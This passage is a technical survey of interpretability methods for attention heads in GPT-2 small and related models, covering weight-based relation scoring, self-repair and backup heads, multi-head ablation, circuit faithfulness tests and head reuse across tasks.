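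Gould, Ho and colleagues conclude that these two heads can perform most of the behaviour, but not on their own. When they replaced the output of everything else with averages, the two heads still promoted nearly the same words, but the model's answers were poor. The answers improved when they also kept heads 8.1, 8.6 and 8.8. This suggests that 8.8 may have a role outside cause and effect, but the evidence is weak because they added the three heads as a group.

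They then reduced the model much further, passing the day's vector through the first MLP and straight on to heads 9.1 and 10.3, with both heads' attention fixed on the day. This gave the right answer for five of the seven days. For Monday, the top answer was "Tuesday" without its leading space, and for Sunday, the copied day scored too high. Adding the layer 9 MLP, which lowers the copied day's score, made all seven answers right.

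The same arrangement also worked for months, except that it produced "Aug" instead of "August" after July. For the numbers from 1 to 100, the first MLP and head 9.1 were enough to get 83 right, although the full model did badly on the same prompts.

When head 9.1 attends to only one word, it acts as the single matrix O V. This matrix contains a "next item" operation that the model doesn't always use well. Even on the day prompts, 9.1 gave the day only 21% of its attention on average, and the answers improved when Gould, Ho and colleagues forced it to attend only to the day. A weight test therefore measures what a head would do if it attended to a word, and an experiment on the running model is needed to find out whether it does.

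Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) made this into a general weight test in *Successor Heads*. For each token in eight ordered sequences, such as days, months and letters, they checked whether a head's weights scored the next item above every other member of the sequence. They call a head a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens, and they found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

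They also checked whether the first layer had already computed the next item. In GPT-2 small, a method for decoding predictions from intermediate vectors recovered the next item less than 1% of the time after that layer. It mostly gave common continuations, such as "morning" after "Sunday". A test for cause and effect would need the same control, since the method might already recover "umbrella" from the vector for "rain" before any late head processes it.

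The model seems to encode position in a sequence in much the same way for days, months and numbers, so one head can handle all of them by advancing this shared code and doesn't need to store every pair. Gould, Ong and colleagues trained a probe on Pythia-1.4B to recover the last digit of numbers written in numerals. The probe also gave the right digit for 94 of 102 other items, including number words, months and Roman numerals.

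Causes and effects have no obvious code of this kind. A head that mapped "rain" to "umbrella" and "fire" to "smoke" might have to store each pair separately, unless earlier layers had already added information about likely effects. We might therefore expect such a head to cover fewer pairs than head 9.1 does.

### Scoring many relations at once

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended the weight test to 20 relations with a method they call MAPS. For a relation R with a list of pairs (s, t), a head's score is

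φ(R) = share of pairs for which t is among the k highest entries in row s of M

For GPT-2 they set k to 1 for copying and 10 for most other relations. A head counts as implementing the relation if its score is at least 15%, so it can qualify even if it fails on most pairs. They run the same test on −M to detect heads that suppress the related word.

The threshold is low, but it separates trained heads from random ones quite well. Elhelo and Geva replaced each head's combined value-output matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and spread. In five of their six models, no random matrix passed for any relation. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, 5 of the 1,200 random matrices passed for at least one relation, compared with 250 trained heads.

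To test whether the scores relate to the model's behaviour, they removed the highest-scoring heads for each relation and asked the model questions that depend on that relation. In Pythia 12B, this lowered accuracy by at least 32% of its original value on all ten relations. Removing the same number of random heads lowered it by at most 13%. For example, accuracy at naming capitals fell from 97% to 0 without the 75 heads selected for that relation, but only to 95% without 75 random heads. Accuracy on unrelated control tasks usually fell much less, by a third in the worst case.

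This is good evidence that the weights can be used to find heads the model uses. It is weak evidence about any single head, however, because the experiment removed between 56 and 150 heads at a time. The sets could include any head with a score above zero, not only those above 15%. The random heads came from outside the selected set and were not matched to it by layer, although relation heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers.

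The evidence from the GPT-2 family is more mixed. In GPT-2 XL, removing 38 heads lowered accuracy on capitals from 88% to 0% without hurting accuracy on the control task. But removing the heads that map things to categories, such as "tiger" to "animal", lowered accuracy on that task from 71% to 32% and on its control task from 71% to 41%. Three of the ten relations had no suitable control task, and six had only one.

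Elhelo and Geva ran their full analysis, which covers 18 relations, on only one GPT-2 model, GPT-2 XL. For GPT-2 medium they report results on copying names and mapping countries to capitals, and for GPT-2 small only on copying names. In GPT-2 small, they found that all three name movers and 21 other heads copy names, together a sixth of the model's heads. So 10.0's ability to copy a name is far from unusual.

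The output of head 8.11, one of the additional heads, depends heavily on the prompt. For 88% of names, its weights promote that same name. When the prompt was "This is a document about" followed by a name, its output promoted that name for only 23% of names. After two examples of a name being repeated, it did so for 92%.

Elhelo and Geva also state that each name mover and negative name mover in GPT-2 small implements many other relations, but cause and effect is not among the 20 they tested. Perhaps the most similar relation they tested is between a job and its workplace, such as "chef" and "kitchen", which is also a loose association with several reasonable answers. In GPT-2 XL, the best head for that relation scored 31%, compared with 98% for capitals. A low score for cause and effect would be hard to interpret, since it might only reflect how many effects a cause can have.

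### Running the test on rain and umbrella

The method would apply to cause and effect with little change. One would collect pairs such as "rain" and "umbrella", "fire" and "smoke", or "virus" and "fever", keeping only those in which both words are single tokens. For each of the 144 heads, one would then compute the share of pairs in which the effect ranks in the top ten when the head attends to the cause.

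The reversed pairs also need testing, because in the sentence about John's packing, a useful head has to read the effect, "pack", and promote "airport", which belongs to the cause.

Association is again the main competing explanation, and a preference for one direction does not rule it out. For example, head 9.1 promotes "Tuesday" after "Monday" but not "Monday" after "Tuesday", although Monday doesn't cause Tuesday.

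A stronger test would use words that have both a familiar cause and a familiar effect, such as "rain", which comes from clouds and can cause floods. When a cause-to-effect head attends to "rain", it should rank "flood" above "cloud", while a head that links associated words could promote both. The two candidates should be about equally common after "rain" in ordinary text. Otherwise, a head that had learned only which words tend to follow "rain" could pass the test.

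Suppose a head places the effect in the top ten for 8 of 40 such words. Its score of 20% is above the MAPS threshold. But if it also places the cause there for 7 of the 40, it shows almost no preference for effects. If it never places the cause there, the head would be worth testing on new words and then removing from the model.

A literature search found no published study that runs this test on cause-and-effect pairs, in GPT-2 small or any other model. In the closest study, *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for heads in InternLM2-1.8B that attend to one member of a related pair and raise the score of its partner relative to the other words in the text so far. They tested seven relations, including "used for", "part of" and "compare", but not cause and effect. Between 5 and 15 heads stood out for each relation,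 and some also worked in the reverse direction.

Ren and colleagues replaced the related terms with single capital letters, because many terms were several tokens long. This also removes familiar word associations, so it would be very useful in a test of cause and effect. But related terms tend to be close together in a sentence, so a head that merely promotes nearby words might pass the test. The printed formula applies the head's matrices to the vector at the current position instead of the vector at the attended word, which may be a mistake.

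### What the weights leave out

Even a head that passed all these controls would only have a fixed link between two words. The entries of M are the same whether the sentence contains "because", "but" or neither. To respond to the connective, the head would have to attend to different words or read a vector that earlier layers had changed, and M captures neither. A positive result would therefore show that the head stores something like general knowledge about what rain leads to, but not that it represents which event causes which in a particular sentence.

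The test could still help explain the patching results for heads 8.8, 10.0 and 11.2 if it were run on word pairs from Lee and colleagues' templates, such as "store" and "shop". If head 10.0's weights alone promote "shop" when the head attends to "store", a stored association would be enough to explain much of the head's effect in those sentences.

However, the first MLP alone can't reproduce the vector that a head in layer 8 or 10 reads at "store". When Elhelo and Geva compared the scores from weights with what GPT-2 XL's heads wrote, the correlation for copying was 0.95 when a head could attend only to the word itself, but 0.65 when it could attend to the rest of the prompt. For capitals, the correlation fell less, from 0.98 to 0.88. They also found few relations in early layers, perhaps because those layers prepare information for later components instead of promoting particular words.

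A head can fail the test and still matter because other heads use its output. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) describes the alternative of multiplying the head's value-output matrix by a later head's query-key or value-output matrix. The product describes how the earlier head's output would affect what the later head attends to or writes. For example, if a head marked "pack" as something that needs a reason, its effect could appear in such a product but not in the ranking of "airport".

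More recent methods use the model's activity to interpret its weights. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) divides a weight matrix into many simple components. Each component reads one direction, writes another, and contributes only when a matching feature is active. On the sentence about Mary and John, the method recovered known steps of the circuit, including signals from heads 3.0 and 5.5 to head 8.6, without using the circuit's labels. A component that was active after "because" but not after "but" would be much better evidence than a high entry in M, because entries in M don't depend on context.

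Some causes also depend on two words together. In "John had to leave his knife at home because he is going to the", neither "leave" nor "knife" alone suggests an airport. Suppose that attending to "leave" changes the logit difference between "airport" and "store" by −1, and attending to "knife" changes it by −0.5. A head that divides its attention equally between them changes it by

½ × (−1) + ½ × (−0.5) = −0.75

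A head's output is a weighted average of what it would write for each word alone, so no other division of attention can make the result positive. A positive result would require an earlier component to combine the two words into one vector, and the head might then only pass that vector on.

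## When other heads take over: redundancy, backup heads and tests on sets

Removing a head can have almost no effect even if the model normally relies on it, because other heads may do the same job once it is gone. In 2022, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues measured direct effects again with the three heads removed and found that other heads were writing the name. They kept the eight with the most influence and called them backup name movers. Only four of these (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like the originals. Among the other four, 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Removing the three heads also made the negative name movers push less strongly against the right name, and 10.7 even began to push towards it.

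In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) re-tested this and found the same pattern. Removing the three name movers changed a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A head's total effect includes its influence through later components, and its direct effect does not. The gap between them is a measure of self-repair, the tendency of later components to make up for a missing one:

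self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Ablating the head removes that 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later components made up for 60% of the removed contribution.

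McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla in *The Hydra Effect*. They ablated whole attention layers, one at a time, on 1,209 factual prompts. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was often local. In two examples, one later attention layer contributed much more after the ablation, while the other attention layers hardly changed.

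Wang and colleagues had guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so favors networks with backups. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it, though it may still have contributed to self-repair in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda moved from layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They found self-repair in several families of models, including GPT-2, mostly for heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later components overcompensated, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. For some heads with a sizeable direct effect, that effect barely predicted how much the logit would change when the head was ablated. No standard correction, such as multiplying every ablation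 result by three, would therefore recover a head's direct effect.

### Where the repair comes from

Some of it needs no other head at all. The last normalisation divides the residual stream by a scale S that grows with the length of the vector. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so the new scale S′ is smaller and every remaining contribution counts for more. If no other component reacts,

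change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the right token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

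This affects the logit difference less. If the difference starts at 3 and the head directly contributes 0.5 to it, the same rescaling restores only about 0.05. Rescaling also cannot change which of two words has the higher logit, because it multiplies both logits by the same factor.

The choice of replacement also matters here. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the scale shrank in 91% of cases when the replacement came from other text, in 99% when it was a mean and in 100% when it was zeros.

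Another part of the repair comes from components that normally work against the ablated head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons in the last MLP often account for much of the repair, but different neurons do so on different prompts. In a 160-million-parameter model, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

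Attention heads can also contribute to self-repair. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7, the negative name mover that suppresses copying. Ablating a head that copies a word leaves 10.7 with less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task to this mechanism.

Other heads seem to start doing the missing work. Rushing and Nanda suggest that name movers and their backups respond to the same signal in the residual stream, and that the name movers normally remove this signal after writing the name. In support, they found that the backups began to move names when given the residual stream that the name movers read. They call the broader theory speculative and note that induction heads and previous token heads do not seem to undergo repair.

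### Whether backups switch on

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. An ordinary ablation tests a component at one alternative value, so it cannot distinguish a backup that activates when a signal disappears from one that always responds in proportion to it. They vary the signal in steps. At a dose λ of 1, the upstream component has its normal activity. At −1 it has its activity from a matching prompt with the opposite answer, and at 0 it is halfway between. They find that a later component's contribution follows a straight line:

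E(λ) = a + γλ

Suppose a = 0.3 and γ = −0.3. In the intact model, the later component contributes 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so it looks irrelevant. It contributes 0.15 when the signal is at half strength and 0.3 when the signal is gone. A switch would instead contribute 0 until the signal fell below some threshold.

Most of the evidence comes from true-or-false questions in four models with seven to nine billion parameters, where 68 of 81 later components had a reliable slope. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses to within about 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 small's circuit for names, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all with negative slopes.

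*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten heads that retrieve earlier words, one after another, from Pythia-410M. As more were removed, copy suppression faded almost to nothing and the backup heads contributed more and more, which looks more like a gradual response than a switch. But when the experimenters removed the retrieval heads' output only from the direct input to selected later heads, the copy-suppressing heads responded and the backups hardly did. So the backups must respond to some other consequence of the ablation, perhaps one that reaches them through intermediate components.

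The disagreement matters less when testing a head, because under either account, removing a backup head can have no effect in the intact model but a large effect when the main heads are missing.

### What removing one head can and cannot show

Head 10.0 could contribute to the model's response to "because" even if ablating it left that response unchanged. For the task about names, *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports testing all 1,024 subsets of ten heads from the circuit. Heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11 contributed substantially in pairs but showed almost no effect when tested one at a time, even though 9.9 and 10.0 are both name movers.

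Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about this for circuit research, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest and will often still stand out when the effect of removing them is partly repaired. They worry more about borderline heads. This concern is serious for cause and effect, because GPT-2 small distinguishes causes from effects only weakly, and any head that helps may well be borderline.

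A large loss is also ambiguous, because later components can do worse after an ablation for different reasons. Suppose a head directly adds 0.2 to the correct logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by 0.9. By the formula, self-repair is −0.9 + 0.2 = −0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. The same −0.7 could arise because the head supplied information that later components need, as the S-inhibition heads do for the name movers, or because the replacement gave those components a vector unlike anything they received in training.

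Separating the two requires a less disruptive intervention. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zeros, holding the normalisation scale fixed, or patching particular paths. If the loss of 0.9 persists when the replacement comes from a closely matched sentence, and path patching traces the loss to a particular later head, damage from an unnatural input becomes a poor explanation.

Direct effects alone also do not show how much the model's answer depends on a head. Repair does not affect them, but they include contributions that later components routinely cancel. In the neuron example, the head's direct effect is 1, but its overall effect on the model's answer is only 0.3. Researchers should report both numbers.

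### Three scores for a set of heads

Wang and colleagues responded to the backup heads by testing the whole circuit in three ways. Let M be the full model and C the circuit. For any set of heads, let F be the average logit difference after mean ablation of all other heads.

The circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the model on its own:

|F(M) − F(C)|

should be small. It was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the performance.

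Faithfulness can be high even if half the mechanism is missing. Wang and colleagues give the example of two identical circuits in an OR arrangement. Someone who finds only one of them has a perfectly faithful explanation. The omission shows up when the known circuit is removed from the model and the model still works. Completeness therefore requires that, for every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

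be small. If F is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is not, and K is the whole of the known circuit, the score in this example is |0 − 1| = 1, the worst possible.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small scores. A search that built K step by step to make the score as bad as possible reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. (The match with the faithfulness percentage is a coincidence.) Some removals therefore affect the circuit and the model very differently, and the circuit does not explain why. The subsets the search found mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

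Minimality checks for passengers. For every head v in the circuit, there should be some subset K for which

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. The subset is necessary because a backup may contribute only when the main heads are absent. Every head passed, in the sense that its removal changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This is a lenient standard, since the experimenters could choose a different K for each head.

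A comparison with a smaller circuit shows that a faithful circuit can still be incomplete. The smaller circuit had 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out the backups, the negative name movers and the three fuzzy heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than that of the full circuit. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete, but the step-by-step search found similarly bad cases for both circuits.

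### Finding the heads that are missing

Gong and colleagues turned the logic of backups into a search. They remove the main heads S and then measure how much more each remaining head u matters:

score(u) = effect of removing u when S is missing − effect of removing u when S is present

A head that matters equally in both cases scores zero, however important it is. The score also reflects interactions among three or more heads, which tests on pairs of heads would miss.

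With the three name movers as S, they ranked the other 141 heads and measured how often a known backup ranked above a head that was not one. Chance is 50%. Their score reached 94.1%, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. The test slightly favors their score, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by a similar before-and-after comparison. The ranking also places some heads that are not backups near the top.

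As a control, Gong and colleagues took 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall disturbance of the output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the score dropped to 40%. So a disturbance of that size is not enough by itself to make the backups important. Adding the heads that the search found to an incomplete circuit reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, leaving about half of the gap.

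### Removing several heads at once

If heads can substitute for each other, an experimenter has to remove them together. The full results for the four heads in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* show what testing each head alone would have missed. The model uses the GPT-2 design with 51 million parameters and was trained on simple stories mixed with a retrieval task. Each test prompt contains a secret code word, then other text, then a request for the code. The four heads are in the first layer, and they stood out because their outputs became much more varied across prompts while the model was learning the task.

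| Heads removed from the first layer | Accuracy | General prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 1.706 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 | 1.712 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 | 1.740 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 | 1.715 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 | 1.725 |
| All four | 0.151 | 1.823 |
| Four others (0, 1, 5 and 7) | 0.847 | 1.802 |
| All sixteen | 0.129 | 3.963 |

Someone who tested only head 3 would have dismissed it. Removing the whole layer ruins the model's predictions in general, but it hurts the task hardly more than removing the four heads does, so the other twelve heads seem to add little to retrieval. The control could have been stronger, because the table of results compares the four heads with only one random set, and there are 495 ways to choose four of the other twelve.

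A joint effect also does not show that every head in the set contributes. The paper repeated the procedure on a model with GPT-2 small's size and design, trained on different web text. Removing six selected heads together lowered accuracy at continuing a repeated sequence from 16.1% to 0.85%, compared with 10.6% for a matched control. When heads were removed individually, three of the six lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points each, and the others by at most 1. These last three may not contribute, or other heads may compensate when one of them is removed. Removing each of them after the rest of the set, as in the minimality test, would help distinguish these possibilities.

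For "because" and "so" sentences, the natural set to test is 8.8, 10.0, 10.10 and 11.2, the four heads that stood out in the two patching studies. This set has only 16 subsets, so one could remove each subset in turn and measure how well the model still distinguishes the two orders of "because". If removing 10.0 or 10.10 alone lowers this measure by 0.05 and removing both lowers it by 0.4, each head probably compensates when the other is removed.

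Testing a set also provides many more layer-matched controls than testing a single head. For the four heads, there are 11 × 45 × 11 = 5,445 control sets that have the same number of heads from each layer and include none of the four, so the lowest possible p-value is about 0.0002.

### Fitting a dial to every head

Running every subset is impractical with more than a few heads. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) instead multiply each head's output by an adjustable number between 0 and 1, called a gate. They keep the model's weights fixed and adjust all the gates together by gradient descent so that the model predicts the right answers as well as possible.

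A gate near 1 is ambiguous, because the head may be useful or may make no difference. Nam and colleagues continue the fitting twice, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once with a slight pressure towards 0. They class the head as facilitating if the gate stays high both times, interfering if it stays low both times, and irrelevant if it follows the pressure.

They applied this to four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters, fitting the gates ten times from different random seeds. Across tasks, 84% of heads counted as facilitating or interfering in at least one run, but far fewer kept the same role in all ten. The share of heads that were facilitating in every run was 0.7% to 1.5% on syntax questions and 18% to 38% on mathematics. On commonsense questions, it was below 5% in three of the models and 18.7% in the largest.

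Two interchangeable heads would produce this result. When the fitting favors closed gates, it can close either head's gate as long as the other stays open, and the choice may depend on the seed. Head A would then count as facilitating and head B as irrelevant in one run, and the next run might give the reverse. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several small sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task and overlap little. If so, a head's role depends on which other heads are active.

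The 84% should be interpreted with care, because more runs can only raise it. On syntax, about 26% of heads were facilitating in a typical run. If each run had picked its 26% at random, about 95% of heads would have been facilitating in at least one of ten runs, and almost none in all ten. The actual figures were about 70% and 1%, so the roles are more stable than chance would predict, but far from fixed.

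A variant of the method would suit the question about cause and effect. Nam and colleagues fitted gates that make a model fail when it must infer a task from examples but preserve its performance when it receives an instruction. They fitted the gates on five tasks, such as giving antonyms, and tested them on a sixth. On the sixth task, performance from examples fell to zero. Performance from instructions survived in most cases, though in one it fell from 98% to 21%. One could similarly look for gates that remove the difference between the two orders of "because" while preserving predictions after "but". This would identify heads to investigate, since gates do not show what a head computes.

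### A set chosen on symbols and tested on language

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, come close to the kind of test that a claim about cause and effect needs. They looked for heads in Pythia-410M that respond to the balance of evidence. To keep familiar word associations from influencing which heads they selected, they used prompts with 200 letters, each B or C, followed by a fixed ending and a choice between two answer words. They measured how much the logit difference between the answers changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150.

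Call this change D. Li and colleagues score a set of heads by two tests, with all the heads altered together:

removal = 1 − |D after ablation| / |D|

recovery = 1 − |D − change produced by patching| / |D|

For patching, they replace the heads' outputs with their average outputs at the other count, in both directions, and average the two scores. If D is 2, ablation reduces it to 0.4, and patching produces a change of 1.5, then removal is 0.8 and recovery is 0.75. A patch that overshot to 2.5 would also score 0.75. Requiring both removal and recovery guards against sets that merely break the model when removed and sets that can shift the answer but that the model does not need.

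The search adds one head at a time, based on what each contributes to the set so far. Depending on how the letters were arranged, sets of 1 to 12 heads removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the count effect. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed 2% to 7%.

In the language task, the model is given sixteen reports about something such as whether an item is open or closed, and must answer whether one state has more support than the other. "The item is not closed" supports "open", and such sentences are balanced so that each state word appears eight times, which means counting words cannot give the answer. Each set of reports is paired with the question in both directions, so a model that always answers "yes" is wrong half the time. Pythia-410M was right 77.2% of the time.

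| Eight heads removed | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Selected on the language task | 15.2 |
| Selected on letters only | 8.2 |
| Random, matched by layer | 0.8 |

Removing the heads chosen on letters does about half as much damage as removing heads chosen on the language task itself, with both measured relative to removing random sets. This is much stronger evidence than a test on held-out prompts of the same kind. In a later run that included GPT-2, accuracy started at 68.1%, and removing the transferred heads lowered it by 4.9 points.

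The letter prompts used for this selection and the language task both ask for "yes" or "no", so the heads may weigh evidence, or they may only help to write one of those two words. Li and colleagues acknowledge this important gap in the test. A separate result suggests that the answer words matter. Heads selected on letters with one pair of answers removed 77% of the count effect when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". The main comparison on language also has no confidence intervals.

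A version for GPT-2 small could select heads on sentences whose answer is a place, such as "airport" or "store", and test them on sentences whose answer is an action. Both groups of sentences would contrast the two orders of "because". If the selected heads only promote places, ablating them should reduce performance on the action sentences no more than ablating their matched controls.

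## Whether a head keeps one role across prompts, and whether the head is the right unit

A label such as "name mover" describes what a head did on the prompts that researchers chose. To test whether it applies more generally, one can write down what the label implies the head will do, then check those predictions on new prompts without changing the label. If head 10.0 is a name mover, it should attend to an earlier name and raise that name's score in sentences of any form. The label is too broad if the head does this only in sentences about giving, and the word "name" is too narrow if the head also does it with colours or companies.

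We can only test whether a head keeps its role across prompts if the model still does the task when the prompts change. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), GPT-2 small preferred the right name on every prompt in the test batch, with a mean logit difference of 3.73. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that the same model, on the same task, preferred the right name on only 57% of prompts and ranked it first among all words on 13%. The gap presumably comes from the prompts. At 57%, which is close to guessing, a head may have little effect because the model has stopped doing the task, even if the head has kept its role.

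### Repeating the right name

Wang and colleagues summarised the circuit for names as a procedure that finds the names, drops any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this procedure with prompts that repeat both names, including the correct one. In one version, "Mary was happy" appears after John and Mary go to the store and before John gives someone a drink. Both names then occur twice, so the procedure would drop both. In another version, "Mary" occurs three times.

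GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary", though less strongly. The original circuit, running on its own, did better than the full model:

| Occurrences of "Mary" | Logit difference, full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | – |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

The circuit's high scores are an artefact of ablation. To run a circuit alone, experimenters ablate everything outside it by replacing it with averages, including any connections between the circuit's heads and particular words that aren't part of the circuit. Only "John" repeats in the original prompts, so the circuit connects the duplicate token heads to the second "John" but not to a second "Mary". The averages therefore removed the information that "Mary" was repeated, and the circuit could suppress only "John", the wrong name. Head 8.6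 attended about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit.

Nainani and colleagues then used path patching to search for circuits for the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads, with 120 connections for two occurrences of "Mary" and 130 for three, up from 110. These circuits recover 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference. The heads' labels thus fit the new prompts better than the procedure did, though one label needed rewording because the S-inhibition heads can suppress either repeated name, not only the subject, "John".

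The effect of a repetition also depends on where it occurs. An informal re-test in 2026 put the extra "Mary" in a place name, "Mary Park", and compared it with "Cedar Park". Over 128 matched pairs, the logit difference fell by only 0.23 on average, about a sixth of the drop that Nainani and colleagues found with two occurrences. The duplicate token heads still gave over half their attention to the earlier "Mary", but the S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John". The name "duplicate token head" still described well where those heads attend, but a repetition they detect evidently does not always lead to much suppression. The re-test included no patching, so the reason is unknown.

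### A signal that depends on "and"

Wang and colleagues found that the circuit passes on the position of the first "John" more than the name itself, but they did not find how it encodes that position. According to *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, the signal mostly encodes whether the repeated name came before or after "and" in "John and Mary".

The evidence comes from patching the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John". When the replacements came from sentences that had other names and filler text that shifted every position, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", the model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where zeroing those outputs counts as 0. When the replacements came from sentences that differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", it kept about 44%. It kept 68% with "plus" and 29% with "including".

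The word "and" matters a great deal here, but apparently as a position marker that distinguishes the two names. In experiments on "because", a head might similarly use the word only to locate the start of a clause. Replacing "because" with "but", or moving it to the front of the sentence, would then change the head's contribution even if the head were insensitive to cause and effect. Replacing "because" with a synonym such as "since" offers a partial check. A head that tracks the causal relation should behave in much the same way with either word.

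### The same heads in a task about colours

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, used a different task. The prompt lists three objects of different colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 small did this poorly, so they used GPT-2 medium, where they first reproduced the circuit for names.

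Of the 32 heads that mattered most for either task, 25 mattered for both. The two sets have 29 and 28 heads, and random sets of those sizes from the model's 384 heads would share about two. Matching the random sets by layer would raise that number, but it would be unlikely to reach 25. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover head mattered only for the task about names, and three heads that collect information about which object the question concerns mattered only for the task about colours.

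The model always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues suspected that the inhibition heads were active but were not singling out the wrong colours. They forced these three heads and the negative mover to divide their attention between the two wrong colours, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. When they intervened on the inhibition heads alone, it rose to 81.5%. Since the experimenters supplied the wrong colours, the gain doesn't show whether the model can find them itself. Better evidence comes from the later mover heads, which attended less to the wrong colours and contributed roughly three times as much to the right one, as expected from their role in the task about names.

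"Copies one of several candidates from the text" therefore describes the mover heads better than "moves names". Reuse supports a broader label when the tasks differ in what the narrow label mentions (here, names) and the head performs the same step in both. Reuse alone is not enough, because a head that helps with every prediction would also appear in every circuit. We also need a task in which the broader label predicts that the head will not matter. Merullo and colleagues point to the task about the years of a war, whose published circuit in GPT-2 small shares almost no reported heads with the circuit for names.

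The evidence from names and from false statements about the iPhone supports the claim that head 10.0 in GPT-2 small copies, and does so in the same way in both cases. A consistent preference for "airport" in the packing sentence would suggest that the head also has a second role.

### Several functions in one head, one function in several heads

Many heads probably have more than one role. A head writes 64 numbers at each position, and different directions in that space can serve different purposes on different texts. For example, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* reports ablating each head in layer 10 on two unrelated tasks: repeating a digit from earlier in the text and predicting the random characters at the end of a web address. Removing head 10.2 hurt performance most on both tasks. Wang and colleagues also list it as a backup name mover.

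Several heads can also share one function. In an AND arrangement, for example, later layers respond only if two heads are active together. If each head is also active in many other sentences, neither should be labeled a detector of the combination, though together they detect it. Ablating either head removes the response, so an experimenter might wrongly conclude that each one detects the combination by itself.

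A sparse autoencoder avoids having to assign functions to heads in advance. Let z be the 768 numbers that a layer's twelve heads jointly pass to the output projection. The autoencoder learns a large set of directions d and approximates z as

z ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant vector and each f is zero or positive. Training favours solutions in which nearly all the f are zero, so that a few directions, called features, account for each z. For layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the autoencoder has 24,576 features, of which about 21 are active at a time. Using the approximation in place of z avoids 83% of the prediction loss that zeroing the layer would cause. The rest is a reminder that the features describe the layer imperfectly.

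Each d consists of twelve blocks of 64 numbers, one for each head. The relative lengths of these blocks give a rough measure of how much each head contributes to the feature:

share of head k = length of block k / sum of the lengths of all twelve blocks

This measure uses only weights. To see what the heads contribute on a particular sentence, one uses the autoencoder's other set of weights, w, which computes the feature's strength from z. Apart from a constant,

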